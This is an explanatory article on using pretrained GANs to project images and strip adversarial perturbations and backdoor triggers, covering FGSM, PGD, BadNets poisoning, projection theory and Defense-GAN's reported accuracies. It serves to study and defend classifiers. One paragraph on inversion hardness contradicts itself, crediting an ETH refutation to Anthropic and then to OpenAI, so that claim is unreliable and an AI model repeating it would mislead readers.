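# Pretrained GANs as image priors for removing adversarial noise and backdoor triggers

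## Altered images and generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks that compete during training. One of them, the generator, turns a short list of numbers into an image. A generator trained only on clean faces can produce little else, so replacing a tampered photograph of a face with the most similar image the generator can make should preserve the face and remove the tampering. Since 2017, security researchers have built defences on this idea, broken several of them, and used the same idea to make attacks.

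An attacker can alter an image in two main ways. Suppose a car's software reads road signs from camera images, and an attacker wants it to read a stop sign as a speed limit. The attacker could add an *adversarial perturbation* to the pixels, a faint pattern computed from the software's parameters and too weak for a person to notice. This works even if nobody tampered with the software's training. The attacker could instead put a *backdoor trigger* on the sign, such as a small yellow sticker. The sticker has little effect on a normally trained model, but it causes the misreading if the attacker interfered with the training beforehand.

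Both have worked in practice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed a photograph by about the smallest step per pixel that an 8-bit image file can store, and GoogLeNet, a well-known image classifier, gave it a different label. The picture became the field's stock example: "panda" before the change and "gibbon" after it, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) spells out. For the sticker, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, stuck an ordinary yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. Their backdoored detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. (They took the note down afterwards, for safety.)

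### Adversarial perturbations

A classifier is a function that takes an image's pixel values and returns a probability for each possible label. Its prediction is the label with the highest probability. The loss, written $J(\theta, x, y)$ for parameters $\theta$, image $x$ and correct label $y$, is large when the correct label gets a low probability. The gradient of the loss measures how quickly it changes with each parameter and pixel value. Training uses the gradient to adjust the parameters so that the loss decreases. An attacker instead uses it to increase the loss by changing the pixels, with the parameters held fixed.

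The attack on the panda, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), does this in a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy alter an image by moving every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. They explain that these small changes have a large effect because they add up. If a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixels, with weights of average magnitude $m$, then shifting each pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels. Random noise of the same strength has no such effect, because its contributions to the sum cancel on average. On MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten digits, one of their networks mislabelled 89.4 percent of the digits they altered with $\epsilon = 0.25$, with an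 average confidence of 97.6 percent in the wrong answers.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines two measures of a perturbation's size that recur throughout the literature. The $L_\infty$ size is the largest change to any one pixel. The $L_2$ size is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If black is 0 and white is 1, turning one pixel of a digit from black to white has size 1 on either measure. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 has an $L_\infty$ size of 0.1 but an $L_2$ size of 2.8. A faint pattern over the whole picture can therefore be larger than a glaring dot in $L_2$ but much smaller in $L_\infty$. Carlini and Wagner accept that neither measure matches human perception perfectly.

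Stronger attacks than FGSM take more steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied in detail, repeats a smaller version of the FGSM step many times and after each one pulls the image back to within the permitted distance of the original. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which led them to conjecture that an attacker with only gradients to go on will not do much better. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works, by minimising

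$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x + \delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $f$ is a term that falls to zero or below once the image gets the label the attacker wants, and a search sets the weight $c$. An attack of this kind, with a chosen wrong label, is *targeted*; an *untargeted* attack settles for any wrong label. The *attack success rate* is the share of altered images on which the attacker gets the result sought.

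Success rates mean little unless we know what the attacker knew. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier and any defence. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the labels the classifier returns, but the attack can still succeed. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) tested a black-box attacker who starts with 150 images, adds synthetic ones labelled by querying the target, trains a substitute classifier on them and alters images to fool the substitute. Many of these images also fool the target, and in the paper's tests they cut the accuracy of undefended classifiers by up to 70 percent.

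An *adaptive* attack goes further than a general white-box method because the attacker designs it against one particular defence after the defenders have fully specified it. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to harden classifiers, shows why such tests matter. It had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95 percent to 0.5 percent, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks then succeeded on every image, which showed that it had stopped only the attacks already tried on it. This concern is greater for GAN defences because they put a complicated and often randomised step in front of the classifier, and gradients are hard to compute through that step. An adaptive attacker can approximate the step with BPDA or average over its randomness with EoT.

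### Backdoors, and what a defender can clean

A backdoor needs preparation. The usual method is *poisoning*, meaning that the attacker slips doctored examples into the training data. Gu and colleagues took a random share of the training images, added a trigger to copies of them, gave the copies the label they wanted and trained the classifier on the lot. The classifier ends up with two rules, the ordinary one and a second that ties the trigger to the attacker's label. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, write the altered image as

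$$(1 - m) \odot x + m \odot p$$

Here $m$ is a mask marking the pixels the trigger covers, $p$ is the trigger's pattern, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel.

On MNIST, the trigger could be as small as one bright pixel in a corner. With a single target label, the error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the backdoor failed on no more than 0.09 percent of triggered digits. Testing the model on clean images will therefore not reveal the backdoor. The road-sign experiments gave similar but less clear-cut results. In one of them, the trigger was a yellow square meant to produce a random wrong label. The backdoored detector's average accuracy on signs with the square was 1.3 percent. A detector without the backdoor averaged 82 percent on those signs and 90 percent on clean ones.

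An attacker also needs few poisoned samples. Li and colleagues describe an attack on face recognition in which about 50 poisoned samples in a training set of 600,000 images were enough for a respectable success rate when the trigger was a pattern such as a pair of glasses. A trigger can also be a photographic filter over the whole picture. Li and colleagues also describe triggers that a person would not notice, including faint perturbations and changes to the lowest bits of the pixel values. Some attackers leave every label correct, so an inspector who compares pictures with labels sees no mismatch. Others alter the model's weights instead of the data.

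Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, draw the basic line between the two threats by timing: attackers implant backdoors during training and apply adversarial perturbations when the finished model is in use. The timing determines what there is to clean. Against an adversarial perturbation, a filter has only the test image to work on, just before classification. Against a backdoor there are more options, and they are easy to confuse:

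- Cleaning the *test image* may remove the trigger, but the backdoor stays in the model, ready for the next triggered image that gets through.
- Cleaning the *training images* may stop the backdoor from forming. It does not repair labels, though. A poisoned stop sign without its sticker still carries the label "speed limit".
- Cleaning the *model* means finding the hidden rule and removing it, often without ever having seen the trigger.

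Here, *purification* means cleaning test or training images with a generative model. Work on the defended model itself is a separate task, although a GAN can also help with that by generating images that the defender uses to probe it.

### How GAN training works

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police. The generator $G$ takes a *latent code* $z$, a list of random numbers, and outputs an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real collection. Training pits them against each other over one quantity:

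$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is an average over real images and rises as the discriminator scores them closer to 1. The second is an average over generated images and rises as the discriminator scores them closer to 0. Training adjusts $D$ to raise the total and $G$ to lower it. $G$ can lower the total only by producing images that the discriminator scores as real. In practice, training alternates between the two networks, updating each for one or a few steps at a time.

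For a fixed generator, the best discriminator gives each image the score $p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$, where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ measure how likely the image is among real and generated pictures. With that discriminator, the total is lowest exactly when the two distributions match, and every score is then one half. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the classical conditions for reaching such an equilibrium do not hold for actual neural networks, and that the usual training methods are practical ways of playing the game rather than exact solutions to it. One common failure is mode collapse, in which the generator keeps producing a few kinds of high-scoring picture and misses the variety of the real collection (Bauer and Bindschaedler, *Generative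 Models for Security*, 2021).

After training, a defender can set the discriminator aside and keep the generator as an *image prior*, a built-in assumption about which pictures are plausible. The generator's *range* is the set of all images it can output. *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Radford, Metz and Chintala, 2015) introduced DCGAN, whose generator turns 100 numbers into a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, which takes 12,288 numbers to write down. Its range is therefore at most a 100-dimensional surface in a 12,288-dimensional space. The surface is also fairly smooth. When Radford and colleagues moved gradually from one latent code to another, a window slowly appeared in a bedroom that had none, and the pictures in between still looked like bedrooms.

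### Whose pictures the generator learned from

Some defenders, such as Samangouei and colleagues, train a GAN on the same images as the classifier they want to protect. Others use a GAN pretrained on a broader or separate collection. The choice matters more for backdoors than for perturbations, because if the classifier's training set contains poisoned images, a GAN trained on that set may learn to reproduce the trigger. An outside GAN avoids this problem if its source is trustworthy, but it may not be able to generate the kinds of images the classifier has to handle.

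DCGAN usually belongs to the first kind. It is a design more than a single product, small enough to train afresh for each task, and Radford and colleagues themselves trained separate models on bedrooms, faces and ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. BigGAN, from Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, is usually of the second kind. One model covers the whole of ImageNet, and its makers released trained generators for others to use. (If the classifier's own task is ImageNet, the distinction disappears.)

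Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) introduced StyleGAN in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. It turns 512 numbers, plus random noise for details such as stray hairs, into an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They released it already trained, along with FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 faces. According to *Synthetic Face Datasets Generation via Latent Space Exploration from Brownian Identity Diffusion* (2024), FFHQ or a variant of it remains the typical training set for StyleGAN models. A StyleGAN is therefore usually an outside model that covers a wide range of people but generates only faces. The original design's image quality dropped sharply on collections as varied as ImageNet, until Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger (2022) changed the training method in *StyleGAN-XL*.

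### The off-range hypothesis

Samangouei and colleagues expected clean images to be close to the generator's range and adversarial images to be further away. If so, *projection*, which replaces an image with the nearest one in the range, should remove the perturbation and keep the content. Everything that follows depends on this expectation, which later researchers extended to backdoor triggers.

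There are decent reasons to believe that projecting an altered image onto a GAN's range removes the alteration. If the range were flat and had DCGAN's dimensions, a change in a random direction would have, on average, only 100/12,288 of its squared length along it, less than one percent, and projection would remove the rest. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy also found that their classifiers were right only on a thin region around the data, so moving a stray image back towards that region seems a sensible repair.

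The claim has stronger support for clean images than for adversarial ones. A mathematical result shows that the average distance from clean images to the generator's range shrinks to zero if the networks have enough capacity and training converges as it should. For adversarial images, Samangouei and colleagues offered a hypothesis and experiments. An attacker does not choose directions at random, and one who knows the generator can look for a harmful change that stays within its range. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had also tested a generative model used as a classifier, which mislabelled 97.5 percent of the digits they altered. Their result does not refute projection, because the model was not filtering images for another classifier, but it shows that modelling the data does not automatically protect against adversarial changes.

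A real generator never reproduces a photograph exactly. The distance from a clean image to the nearest image in the generator's range, called the *representation error*, may be much larger than the perturbation. By the triangle inequality, a perturbation changes an image's distance from the range by at most the perturbation's $L_2$ size. When the representation error is much larger than the perturbation, a clean photograph and its altered copy are therefore about equally far from the range, and projection may remove more from the picture than the attacker added to it.

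Whether a pretrained GAN can reproduce a backdoor trigger depends on the trigger. A face generator has probably never learned to draw a yellow square on a cheek. But Karras and colleagues note that StyleGAN draws eyeglasses and hats successfully, so a trigger shaped like a pair of glasses may lie well within its range.

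## Projecting an image onto what a generator can produce, 2017 to 2018

A generator runs in one direction only, from a latent code to an image. To project an image $x$, a defender has to search for the code whose output comes closest to it:

$$\min_z \; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

The generator's weights stay fixed and only the code changes. When the search ends at a code $\hat z$, the generated image $G(\hat z)$ entirely replaces the original as the cleaned image.

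The usual method is gradient descent with several random starts, which Defense-GAN later adopted:

1. Draw a random code and generate its image.
2. Measure the squared distance to $x$, and compute how it would change with each number in the code.
3. Move the code a small step in the direction that shortens the distance. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred or several thousand times.
4. Start again from a new random code. After the last start, keep the code that came closest.

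### Why the search misses the closest image

The restarts are necessary because the problem is non-convex, meaning that the distance can have several separate valleys and gradient descent only goes downhill. A toy generator with one latent number and two pixels shows how this happens:

$$G(z) = (\max(z, 0), \; \max(-z, 0))$$

Positive codes brighten the first pixel and negative codes brighten the second, so the range is an L made of two half-lines. If the target is the image (2, 1), the closest image in the range is (2, 0), at a distance of 1, and its code is 2. A search that starts from a negative code settles at −1 instead, because every small step away from −1 makes the match worse. The image there is (0, 1), at a distance of 2 from the target. If each start is equally likely to be positive or negative, ten starts will all miss (2, 0) about once in a thousand searches.

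The operation $\max(\cdot, 0)$, known as ReLU, is standard in neural networks. A real generator contains thousands of ReLUs, and each can bend the range. For ReLU generators without added constants, *Denoising guarantees for optimized sampling schemes in compressed sensing* (2025) gives an upper limit on the number of flat subspaces that together contain the whole range. With 20 latent numbers and one intermediate layer of 400 units, the limit is about $5 \times 10^{40}$. Finding the nearest point on one flat piece is easy, but knowing which piece to search is hard.

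No efficient method is likely to work for every generator. Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019), in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, proved that even deciding whether some code reproduces a given output exactly is NP-complete for a four-layer ReLU network. Duman Keles and Hegde (2023), in *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models*, derived more specific lower bounds on the running time, which grow exponentially with the size of the code. Those bounds are no longer supported, because they assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis or a stronger version of it, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis. The NP-completeness result does not depend on the hypothesis. Faster projection is also unlikely soon, since Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm amounts to exhaustive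 search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

All these results concern the worst case, and trained generators may be much easier to invert. Lei and colleagues also showed that exact inversion is fast, with high probability, if the weights are random, each layer is at least 2.1 times as wide as the one before, and the target is in the generator's range. Lipton and Tripathi tested trained DCGANs on 1,000 images that the generator had made in *Precise Recovery of Latent Vectors from Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017). Plain gradient descent recovered at least 98 percent of the codes at every success threshold they used.

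For a real photograph, nobody knows the closest image the generator can produce, so the search result cannot be checked against it. In practice, "projection" means replacing an image with the closest one the search finds. There is evidence that gradient descent misses closer images. *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* (2020) introduced an analytical method, Latent-Pursuit, that reconstructed clean images from trained GANs better than gradient descent did. The search is also slow. Lei and colleagues reported that a single MNIST digit took several minutes on average and could need several restarts.

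### Generative priors in compressed sensing

The idea of using a generator's range as an assumption about images took hold outside security, in compressed sensing. This is the problem of reconstructing an image from fewer measurements than it has pixels, as when a hospital wants a usable scan from fewer readings. The measurements are

$$y = A x^* + \eta$$

where $x^*$ is the unknown image, each row of $A$ describes one measurement, and $\eta$ is noise. Infinitely many images fit such data, so the method must assume something about which are plausible. The traditional assumption is sparsity: after a suitable transformation, most of the numbers that describe the image are zero or nearly so.

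Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, assumed instead that the image lies near the range of a trained generator. They searched for a code by minimising

$$\|A G(z) - y\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_2^2$$

The second term penalizes codes far from those the generator received in training. If the measurements are all the pixels, $A$ drops out and the first term becomes the projection objective. Bora and colleagues credit earlier work on this special case, including Creswell and Bharath (2016).

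For digits, they used a variational autoencoder, which has a generator but no discriminator, with 20 latent numbers, and ran ten random starts of 1,000 steps each. With 25 random measurements per digit, the method matched the accuracy that Lasso, a standard technique based on sparsity, reached with 400. For faces, they used a DCGAN with 100 latent numbers and CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. Each picture consists of 12,288 numbers. From 500 measurements, two starts of 500 steps each produced recognisable faces, while Lasso produced a blur.

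The generator's advantage disappeared as measurements were added. On digits, its accuracy levelled off after about 100 measurements, and Lasso overtook it somewhere above 500. On faces, Lasso was better above 5,000. Lasso's reconstruction can keep improving with more measurements until it matches the image, whereas the generator can only return an image in its range. This restriction is most damaging when every pixel is known, as it is for a defender projecting a photograph.

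### Correction by Projection

Tripathi, Lipton and Nguyen (2018) applied the search to denoising in *Correction by Projection*. They too expected that a GAN trained on clean images could not reproduce the noise. They trained a DCGAN on CelebA and projected faces with Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount to every pixel value.

Their DCGAN was trained on codes of 100 numbers between −1 and 1, but gradient descent can push a number outside that range. Such a number can be moved back to the nearest endpoint, but they preferred *stochastic clipping*, from Lipton and Tripathi's earlier paper, which replaces it with a random number from inside the range, because a training code almost never has a number exactly at an endpoint. They measured quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic scale on which an increase of 10 decibels means a tenth of the mean squared error.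 On noisy versions of the GAN's own faces, the search scored 32.38 decibels without clipping, 33.04 with clipping to the nearest endpoint and 33.40 with stochastic clipping.

They then compared projection with BM3D, a strong conventional denoiser that uses similar patches within an image. At a noise level of 127, projection scored 33.4 decibels against 29.10 for BM3D, and at 184 it scored 22.0 against 18.55. (The paper calls these levels variances in its text but labels them $\sigma$ in its table.) In both cases, projection left less than half as much squared error as BM3D. Unlike basic projection, BM3D also requires the noise level as an input.

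The projected faces came out too smooth, and the recovered codes differed from the true ones in a consistent direction. Tripathi and colleagues estimated this bias from 400 generated faces by subtracting the average recovered code from the average true code. Adding the difference to recovered codes raised PSNR from 17.1 to 18.01 decibels on those faces, and from 18.43 to 19.02 on real photographs. The correction requires knowing the noise level.

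These results are weaker evidence for a defence than they look. The winning score of 33.4 matches the one for generated faces, which are in the generator's range by construction, so the comparison with BM3D was probably made on the easiest possible images. A score of 19.02 on real photographs corresponds to a typical error of about 29 brightness levels out of 255, while the perturbation that made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon changed each value by about one level. Tripathi and colleagues also found that the methods gave similar results at low noise, and adversarial perturbations are faint by design.

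### Random noise and chosen noise on a flat range

The estimate that projection removes more than 99 percent of a random change, for a flat range with DCGAN's dimensions, follows from the ratio of the range's dimension to that of the image space. If the range is a $k$-dimensional subspace of the $n$-dimensional space of images, projecting Gaussian noise onto it keeps, on average, a share $k/n$ of the noise's energy, meaning its squared length. This is because the axes can be rotated so that the first $k$ lie in the subspace, and projection then keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero. Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, so its energy is, on average, spread evenly over all $n$ coordinates.

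Take $n = 784$, the number of pixels in an MNIST digit, and $k = 100$. The surviving share is $100/784$, or about 12.8 percent. Random noise of length 4 has energy 16, of which about 2.04 is left after projection, so its length shrinks to

$$4 \times \sqrt{100/784} \approx 1.43$$

Suppose an attacker who knows the subspace picks a perturbation of length 1.5 inside it. Its last 684 coordinates are already zero, so projection removes nothing. This perturbation starts with about a seventh of the random noise's energy but has more left after projection. The 12.8 percent is an average over all directions, and an attacker can choose a direction in which all the energy remains.

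Staying inside the subspace makes the attack harder. For a unit that computes a weighted sum of the pixels, the most effective perturbation of a given length points along the weights. An attacker confined to the subspace can use only the part of the weights that lies within it. If the weights pointed in a random direction, that part would have about 36 percent of their length, and the attacker would need a perturbation 2.8 times as long for the same effect. But a good classifier has to respond to at least some of the directions in the subspace, because the difference between a 4 and a 9 lies along them. Attackers later found adversarial examples inside the ranges of real GANs.

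### The theorem for Gaussian noise

Real ranges are bent, and the search may fail, so the calculation for a flat subspace proves nothing about them. Heckel, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Rate-Optimal Denoising with Deep Neural Networks*, a paper on image denoising, proved that essentially the same reduction holds for a certain class of generators. Their theorem needs four assumptions:

- The clean image is exactly in the range of the generator, or close enough that the mismatch adds only a proportional error.
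- The generator is a fully connected ReLU network with no added constants, and its weights are independent random draws from a Gaussian distribution.
- Each layer is sufficiently wider than the one before.
- The noise is Gaussian, with average total energy $\sigma^2$ spread evenly over the pixels, and is not too strong.

The algorithm is gradient descent, except that before each step it compares the current code $z$ with its negative $-z$ and switches if the negative gives a closer image. For such random networks, the distance is smallest near the true code $z^*$, but it may also have a shallow valley near some negative multiple of $z^*$, where the search could get stuck. The proof shows that gradient descent moves away from zero and makes progress everywhere except around these two points. If it ends up in the wrong valley, flipping the sign takes it to the one near $z^*$. A single start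 from any nonzero code is therefore enough.

After enough steps, and with high probability, the output satisfies

$$\|G(\hat z) - x^*\|_2^2 \;\lesssim\; \sigma^2 \, \frac{k}{n}$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ omits a factor that grows with the number of layers and with the logarithm of the layer widths. Apart from that factor, the result is the same as for a flat subspace. The logarithm appears because a ReLU generator's range is made of many flat pieces, and noise could align with any of them. Strong alignment with a particular piece is so unlikely that even a huge number of pieces raises the limit only modestly.

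A trained GAN does not satisfy these assumptions. Its weights come from training, and its layers are far too narrow. The width condition contains the number of layers raised to the power 180, which for two layers is already about $10^{54}$ before the constants. Heckel and colleagues describe their bounds as highly conservative, and their experiments support this. In a random network with 1,500 outputs, the error grew in proportion to $\sigma^2 k/n$ as long as $k$ was small. In two networks trained on MNIST, with 10 and 20 latent numbers, the error again rose roughly in proportion to the energy of the noise. The sign check was often unnecessary.

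So the assumptions about the network may not matter very much, but the assumption about the noise matters because an attacker has no reason to spread a perturbation's energy evenly over all directions.

For arbitrary noise, a much weaker guarantee follows from the triangle inequality. Let $r$ be the representation error, and let $\epsilon$ be how much further the found image is from the noisy one than the true nearest image is. Then

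$$\|G(\hat z) - x^*\|_2 \;\le\; r + 2\|\eta\|_2 + \epsilon$$

Bora and colleagues proved a bound of the same form for compressed sensing, with larger constants. Neither bound guarantees that projection reduces the noise. The factor of 2 allows projection to make a perturbation larger, which can happen on a bent range but not on a flat subspace. In the toy generator with the L-shaped range, suppose the clean image is (1, 0). A perturbation of length 0.72 moves it to (0.49, 0.51), which is slightly closer to the other arm of the L than to the arm it started on. Exact projection then returns (0, 0.51), which is 1.12 away from the clean image.

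*A Geometric Understanding of Denoising Autoencoder with Applications to Image Denoising* (Yan, Lai and Liao, 2026) works out the same geometry for smooth curved surfaces. A surface's reach is the largest distance within which every point has exactly one nearest point on the surface. A flat plane has infinite reach, and a sphere's reach is its radius. Within the reach, projection removes the noise that points away from the surface and leaves the noise that runs along it. For Gaussian noise, the remaining noise again has energy of order $k/n$ times the total. Beyond the reach, or where the surfaces for different kinds of image meet, the nearest point can change abruptly.

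They tested denoising autoencoders, networks that learn from pairs of noisy and clean images, rather than GANs. When they added two draws of noise to the same handwritten 1, the network returned a 1 for one draw and something like a 7 for the other. The noise had a length of about 20, five times the length in the 784-pixel example. An attacker who can aim for the boundary between the two digits should need much less noise.

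### Three parts of the output error

A projected image can differ from the clean original for three reasons. On a flat range they separate exactly. Write $P$ for exact projection onto the subspace and $e$ for the amount by which the search misses the exact answer:

$$G(\hat z) - x^* = (P x^* - x^*) + P\eta + e$$

The first term is the representation error, the second is the surviving noise, and the third is the optimisation error. Bora and colleagues divided the error similarly, with the error from too few measurements in place of surviving noise, and tried to find out which part was largest.

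They first ran the search on images the generator had made, so the representation error was zero. Reconstruction was almost perfect from very few measurements, which suggests that the optimisation error was small. They then estimated the representation error by running the search on real images the generator had not seen in training, with every pixel available. The average squared error per pixel was 0.005 for digits and 0.020 for faces. With only 100 measurements for a digit and 500 for a face, the total errors were about 0.009 and 0.028, so representation error made up most of both. This estimate assumes that the search works as well on real images as on generated ones. If it does not, some of what they counted as representation error is optimisation error.

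Over 784 pixels, 0.005 per pixel adds up to a squared distance of 3.9, or a distance of about 2.0. Projecting a clean digit therefore moved it further than the perturbation of length 1.5 would have. Whether projection helps depends on how strong the noise is. A rough estimate treats that generator's range as a flat 20-dimensional space. Projecting a digit with random noise of length 4 would then leave it about 2.1 from the clean digit, a clear improvement. With random noise of length 1.5, the result would be about 2.0 away, which is worse than doing nothing. A classifier may still read the projected digit correctly, since the loss of detail isn't aimed at changing the label. But it can also misread a clean image that it would have classified correctly without the defence.

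The obvious remedy is a more expressive generator, one that can draw more kinds of image in finer detail. With more latent dimensions it will usually come closer to a clean photograph, but it can also fit more of the noise. Gunn, Cocola and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Latent Generative Priors for Compressed Sensing and Inverse Problems*, give an exact formula for this trade-off in the case of a linear generator. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in each pixel, and $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ measure how much clean images vary in each direction, then the average squared error with $k$ latent dimensions is

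$$k\sigma^2 + \sum_{j=k+1}^{n} s_j^2$$

The first term is surviving noise and the second is representation error. Adding one more dimension adds $\sigma^2$ to the first and removes the next $s_j^2$ from the second, so it reduces their sum as long as $s_j$ is larger than $\sigma$. The two MNIST networks of Heckel and colleagues showed the same pattern. The one with 10 latent numbers reproduced clean digits less well than the one with 20, but its error grew only about half as fast as noise increased. The third part of the error may also grow with the latent dimension. Lei and colleagues found that their layer-by-layer method beat gradient descent mainly when that dimension was large.

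According to the formula, the best generator has more dimensions when the noise is weaker. For noise as faint as a typical adversarial perturbation, that means a generator that keeps almost every direction in which clean images vary, which removes little of the noise. The formula also underestimates how much of an attacker's perturbation can survive projection, because $k\sigma^2$ is an average for random noise. A perturbation chosen inside the generator's range keeps all of its energy whether $k$ is 10 or 1,000, and a larger $k$ gives the attacker more directions to choose from.

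## The first defences built on GAN projection, 2017 to 2018

Two groups independently put GAN projection in front of a classifier at almost the same time. Ilyas, Jalal and colleagues (2017) called their version Invert-and-Classify in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, and Samangouei and colleagues called theirs Defense-GAN. Both reported strong protection, but later attacks overturned those results, so the accuracies below show only what the defenders measured at the time.

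### One procedure in two versions

Ilyas and colleagues took their search from the compressed-sensing method of Bora and colleagues, and treated an incoming image as a noisy measurement of a clean one. Invert-and-Classify has three steps:

1. Project the input $x$ by gradient descent from one random code, and call the final code $z^*$.
2. If the distance $\|G(z^*) - x\|_2$ is at least $\eta$, a threshold that the defender sets, reject the input as unnatural.
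3. Otherwise, classify $G(z^*)$.

The threshold matters because the search always returns an image. If the input is a photograph of a truck, a search using a face generator will still return a face, and without the threshold the classifier would label that face with no sign of an error. The group's pseudocode omits this rejection step. They used the generator half of a variational autoencoder for digits and a GAN variant called BEGAN for faces.

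Defense-GAN has no rejection step in its basic form. It runs $L$ steps of gradient descent from each of $R$ random starts and keeps the closest image, usually with $L = 200$ and $R = 10$. Samangouei and colleagues chose a Wasserstein GAN because this kind of GAN trains more stably. Its objective is

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[D(G(z))]$$

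The objective no longer uses the original's logarithms. The discriminator gives each image a score and is trained to widen the gap between the average scores of real and generated images, while the generator is trained to close it.

The defender can train the classifier on the original images (Defense-GAN-Orig) or on the generator's reconstructions of them (Defense-GAN-Rec). Training on reconstructions lets the classifier adapt to the generator's flaws. The choice would hardly matter if the generator reproduced clean images almost perfectly, and on MNIST the difference was small. It was larger on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. With the usual settings and no attack, one classifier scored 91.5 percent when trained on reconstructions and 83.7 percent when trained on originals. The generator was evidently losing details of the clothes that the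 classifier relied on when trained on originals.

### What the theory covers

The case for leaving clean images unharmed rests on a theorem from Kabkab, Samangouei and Chellappa (2018), in *Task-Aware Compressed Sensing with Generative Adversarial Networks*. If $G_t$ is the generator after $t$ training steps, then under ideal conditions

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \min_z \|G_t(z) - x\|_2 \right] = 0$$

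Samangouei and colleagues proved that the average representation error shrinks to zero in ideal training. This error is the distance between a real image and the closest image the generator can produce. The proof starts from the known result that, in such training, the distribution of generated images converges to that of real ones. Any region the generator cannot reach must then contain almost no real images, and the generator can reproduce the rest exactly. They concluded that projection should not affect a classifier's performance on clean images.

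The ideal conditions are that both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum at every update and every generator update improves the objective. Kabkab and colleagues concede that these conditions may be too strict in practice. A more basic problem is that the proof assumes real and generated images both have a probability density over the whole space of pixel values. A generator with fewer latent numbers than pixels has no such density, because its range has zero volume in that space. These defences use such generators, so the assumptions cannot all hold, and the theorem is better treated as an intuition that needs experimental testing.

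It proves nothing about attacked images, for which Samangouei and colleagues relied on the off-range hypothesis. Ilyas and colleagues added that a classifier can behave unpredictably far from natural images because it has never trained on anything there. Neither point shows that a permitted perturbation cannot move the projected image across the classifier's decision boundary, and the defenders had no proof of this.

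### Accuracy on digits and clothing

Samangouei and colleagues tested four classifiers, A to D, on the 10,000 test images of each dataset. The main attack was FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.3$, which changes each pixel by up to about 76 of 255 brightness levels, compared with about one in the panda image. They also used the Carlini-Wagner attack and a variant of FGSM that starts with a small random change. They compared Defense-GAN with an earlier filter called MagNet and with *adversarial training*, which adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training set.

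On MNIST, classifier A was 99.7 percent accurate without an attack. White-box FGSM reduced its accuracy to 21.7 percent with no defence and to 98.8 percent with Defense-GAN. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, accuracy was 14.1 percent without the defence and 98.9 percent with it. Defense-GAN's lowest accuracy on MNIST, across all four classifiers and all three white-box attacks, was 91.6 percent.

The table gives classifier A's accuracy in percent under FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.3$. The Defense-GAN row shows results for classifier A trained on reconstructions, and the black-box columns show results for attacks crafted on one of the two substitute classifiers.

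| Defence | MNIST, white-box | MNIST, black-box | Fashion-MNIST, white-box | Fashion-MNIST, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 54.3 | 10.2 | 36.5 |
| Defense-GAN | 98.8 | 91.4 | 87.9 | 47.9 |
| MagNet | 19.1 | 67.1 | 8.9 | 33.1 |
| Adversarial training | 65.1 | 96.7 | 79.7 | 69.5 |

Adversarial training did better than Defense-GAN in both black-box columns, but its results were erratic. With classifier B and the same substitute, it scored 11.2 percent on MNIST, while Defense-GAN scored 88.4 percent.

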